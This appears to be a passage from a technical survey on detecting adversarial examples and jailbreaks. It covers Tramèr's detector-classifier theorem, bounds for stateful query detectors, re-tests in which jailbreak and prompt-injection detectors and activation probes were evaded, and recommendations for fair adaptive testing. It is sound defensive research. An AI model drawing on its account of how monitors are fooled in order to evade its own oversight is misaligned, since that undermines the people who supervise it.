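*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that researchers now commonly test language-model defences on fixed collections of known jailbreaks that worked against earlier models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Several defences that stopped most of 420 fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, and selecting these as vulnerable may explain part of the increase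 in successful attacks.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector can always be turned into a robust classifier. A classifier is robust for an image at distance ε if it correctly labels every altered version within that distance. A detector has an easier task because it may reject altered versions. It is robust if it correctly labels the original image and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε.

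Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the query. If the detector accepts the query, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects the query, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust for an original image *x*, and *x̂* is an altered version within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the label is correct. If it rejects *x̂*, the search finds at least one accepted image, because *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Every image in the search is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so any that the detector accepts has the correct label.

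A model whose input is a single number shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original dog is at 0 and the original cat is at 8. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "dog" and everything from 7 to 9 "cat", and rejects all other inputs. It is robust at ε = 6, because moving the dog by up to 6 never produces the label "cat". The new classifier searches up to 3 in each direction. If an attacker moves the dog to 3, the search covers 0 to 6 and finds only "dog". At 5, the search covers 2 to 8 and finds only "cat", so the classifier mislabels an input that the detector would have rejected. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

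The classifier is far too slow to use. Even if ε/2 allows each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image to change by at most one brightness level, there are 3<sup>3,072</sup> ≈ 10<sup>1,466</sup> images to search. Faster search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted image when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any query that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. It would also reject unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so some honest customers' queries would go unanswered.

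### Checking published claims

The construction needs extra computation but no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If so, a slow classifier with record robustness would be almost as surprising as a fast one. A reader can therefore compare a detector's claimed robustness with that of the best classifier at half the distance.

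Tramèr adds up a detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's error on ordinary images. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, a total of 44%, so the detector should be robust for at least 56% of images at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust for only 10% of images at a distance of 2.

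Four of the detectors described earlier also imply better classifiers than existed in 2021.

| Detector | Images | Largest change | Claimed robustness with detection | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean distance) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean distance) | At least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4 levels per pixel | At least 96% | 85% |
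| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20 levels per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |

The same was true of 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined. The claims could still be true if the designers made a breakthrough without noticing. More likely, most of them tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr had to treat those results as estimates of the worst case. One claim, by Raghuram and colleagues, was plainly too strong. In their test on handwritten digits, the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which would allow it to turn a 3 into a real 8.

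Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. One certified detector was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images to changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, and a certified classifier was robust on 39% to changes of up to 4 levels.

The classifier figures are five years old, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

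### Detectors outside the theorem

Tramèr's proof requires a detector whose decision depends on the query alone. A stateful detector may accept an image from one client and reject the same image from another who has just sent 50 similar ones, so the proof's classifier has no fixed set of accepted images to search. Even if every image has an undetected adversarial example nearby, a stateful detector can be useful if finding that example takes too many queries or accounts. This advantage disappears if the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model.

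The proof also requires a measure of distance between the original input and the altered one. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any natural prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover probes that detect jailbreaks. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) add that the theorem doesn't apply when attacker and defender have limited computing power, or when the defender compares the share of flagged inputs in a batch with the usual share. The traffic-window tests described earlier judge batches in a similar way.

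A different theoretical limit applies to filters for language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles take a long series of steps to solve, and using more computers doesn't speed them up. Under this assumption, the paper proves that for some possible language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The theorem doesn't show that today's models behave this way. It also doesn't directly cover a probe that monitors the whole reply, because the probe can use all of the target model's own computation.

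### The trade-off for stateful detectors

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) analyzes a stateful detector that converts each query to a list of features and flags it if those features are within a threshold τ of any stored query's. The attacker estimates a gradient by adding random noise with standard deviation β to every pixel value in a natural image. A higher β puts the attack queries farther apart, so the provider has to raise τ to catch them, which makes the detector flag more unrelated images too.

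They start with a simplified detector that rounds every number to the nearest integer and flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of a stored query. Each natural image comes from a cluster around its own integer point, and a false positive occurs when an image rounds to a different point. For images of *d* numbers, they derive

TPR ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))<sup>*d*</sup> · (1 − FPR)

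where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *d* = 1 and an FPR of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of attack queries if β is 0.25, and at most 39% if β is 1. Accepting an FPR of 10% would raise the second limit only to 44%.

The formula is exact for this last step of the proof only when *d* = 1. For larger *d* it is still valid but looser than necessary. For example, when *d* = 2, β = 1 and the FPR is 1%, the formula gives a limit of 62%, while the exact probability would give 16%.

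The more general result replaces rounding with any feature extractor *H* that satisfies

*K*<sub>L</sub>‖*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − *H*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)‖ ≤ *K*<sub>U</sub>‖*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>‖

for all pairs of images. In other words, the extractor multiplies every distance by a factor between *K*<sub>L</sub> and *K*<sub>U</sub>. The proof has three steps:

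1. The detector can flag a noisy copy only if the noise has a length of at most τ/*K*<sub>L</sub>.
2. It always flags two natural images that are within τ/*K*<sub>U</sub> of each other, so a low FPR requires most natural images to be farther apart than that.
3. If the average distance between natural images is *M*, at most a share *M* · *K*<sub>U</sub>/τ of pairs can be farther apart than τ/*K*<sub>U</sub>. This means that τ can be at most *K*<sub>U</sub> · *M*/(1 − FPR).

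Combining the steps gives

TPR ≤ probability that the noise length is at most (*K*<sub>U</sub>/*K*<sub>L</sub>) · *M*/(1 − FPR)

The limit on detection therefore falls when the attacker uses more noise and rises when natural images are farther apart. A large *K*<sub>U</sub>/*K*<sub>L</sub> also raises it, because the extractor can then shrink the distances between near-copies while stretching those between different images.

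For realistic values, the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose natural images, each made of 3,072 numbers, are 15 apart on average, *K*<sub>U</sub> equals *K*<sub>L</sub>, and the FPR is 0.1%. The noise length is about 55β, so with β = 0.01 it is 0.55, far below the limit of 15.02. The bound then allows a TPR of practically 100%. The bound drops below 50% only when β exceeds about 0.27, more than a quarter of the full brightness range. Raising the FPR to 1% moves the limit only from 15.02 to 15.15. The FPR here is per pair of images, so a provider that stores many queries needs a far lower FPR.

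Real extractors don't meet the assumption either. Blacklight's rounding can give two different images identical features. *K*<sub>L</sub> would then have to be zero, and the bound would set no limit. A similarity encoder that compresses 3,072 numbers to 256 has the same problem.

Hooda and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted pattern when they tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA on random sets of a million small images and a million ImageNet photographs. They measured detection on 100 images at several noise levels. A higher TPR always came with a higher FPR, and more noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both extractors did badly once β exceeded 0.01. PIHA appeared to have the larger *K*<sub>U</sub>/*K*<sub>L</sub> and detected more attack queries, as the theory predicts, but comparing only two extractors gives weak evidence. The experiments support the direction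 of each effect but don't test the numerical bound.

More noise also weakens the attack. Gradients that Hooda and colleagues estimated with a larger β raised the classifier's error less. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack stopped working when its steps were large enough to avoid detection. An attacker can therefore lower the risk of detection by accepting a slower attack, but the slowdown required differs between attacks.

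### Independent re-tests

In independent tests, detectors have repeatedly proved weaker than their designers reported. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* re-tested ten methods for images and concluded that adversarial examples are "significantly harder to detect than previously appreciated". *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that detectors that look for similar queries were also vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* reached a similar conclusion about recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

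Detectors that read a language model's activations have fared no better. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 53% against a detector whose designers had reported 0%. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), the true-positive rate of another detector, HiddenDetect, fell to nearly zero. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that the true-positive rate of its own probe fell from 100% to 48% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

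The attackers in these activation tests had access to the model's weights, so the results don't measure how often a client could evade the detectors through the API. The 2023 attack on stateful detectors is more relevant to providers because it needs only queries and answers.

### How defenders have replied

Query Provenance Analysis counters adaptive attacks by judging a whole sequence of queries. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the 2023 adaptive attack succeeded 4% of the time against it, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Lee, Fang and Chang use the target model's soft labels to remove false positives, which lets them set a looser similarity threshold that is harder for attackers to stay below. They also keep the random choices in their similarity measure secret, because an attacker who could predict them might find similar queries that the detector measures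 as different.

In their own designers' experiments, both detectors did well against an attack that adjusts to the responses it receives, which is a harder test than a fixed attack. But that attack was built to evade detectors that look for similar queries. An attacker who knew the newer detection rules might try to disguise the sequence of queries too.

Defenders can also choose a signal that the attacker can't change without weakening the attack. The replacement detector in *Revisiting JBShield* uses Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual activations along directions linked to refusal. A jailbreak has to suppress activity along these directions to get an answer, but it must also look like a harmless prompt to avoid detection. The strongest attacker in the paper's own test succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

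A provider can also combine detectors that rely on different information. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, the attack that halved the probe's TPR lowered a separate text classifier's TPR only from 62.5% to 60%. However, the attacker had targeted only the probe, so a test of the combination would need an attacker who tries to fool both.

Doing extra computation after seeing a query may also help the defender. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task in which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does this can withstand attackers who would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial, and they cite an earlier study in which several practical defences of this kind used more computation than fixed ones but were no more robust.

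### What a fair test reports

A fair test has to include an attacker who targets the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes to the input stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. The success rate matters because a weak attack can make a detector look strong. For example, an attack that fails even when it is allowed to change an image without limit is probably flawed.

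Tests should include human attackers as well as programs, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that periodic human red-teaming was still necessary alongside synthetic tests. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could create jailbreaks, so tests should cover the whole system that customers use.

The benign queries should resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for an FPR of 5% per prompt using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They applied these thresholds to benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. A detector based on how activations change from layer to layer flagged 12% to 27% of them, depending on the target model. Chance can't explain the increase, because a threshold based on 200 prompts should usually give an FPR between about 2% and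 9% on similar prompts.

Setting the threshold on real-user prompts controlled the FPR better but also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain types. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR separately for each type of attack. They used existing jailbreak prompts, so their study doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

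If the provider bans accounts, the test results should also include the share of honest clients who would be banned over a realistic period. The test should use the same threshold for the adaptive attack and the benign traffic, since a provider can't set different thresholds for attackers and customers.

An attacker's success rate is hard to interpret without the cost of an attack. Suppose 7% of attempts succeed, independently of one another, and each costs one cent. An attacker then needs about 14 attempts per success on average, which cost 14 cents. If each failure also loses the attacker an account that costs $5 to replace, the average cost per success rises to about $67.

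For adversarial examples, a test of the detector should count the queries and accounts an attacker needs for each example and measure how visible the final change is. For model extraction, it should report the quality of the copy along with the number of queries and accounts. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT could force an attacker to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model, but the fraudulent networks described earlier had far more.
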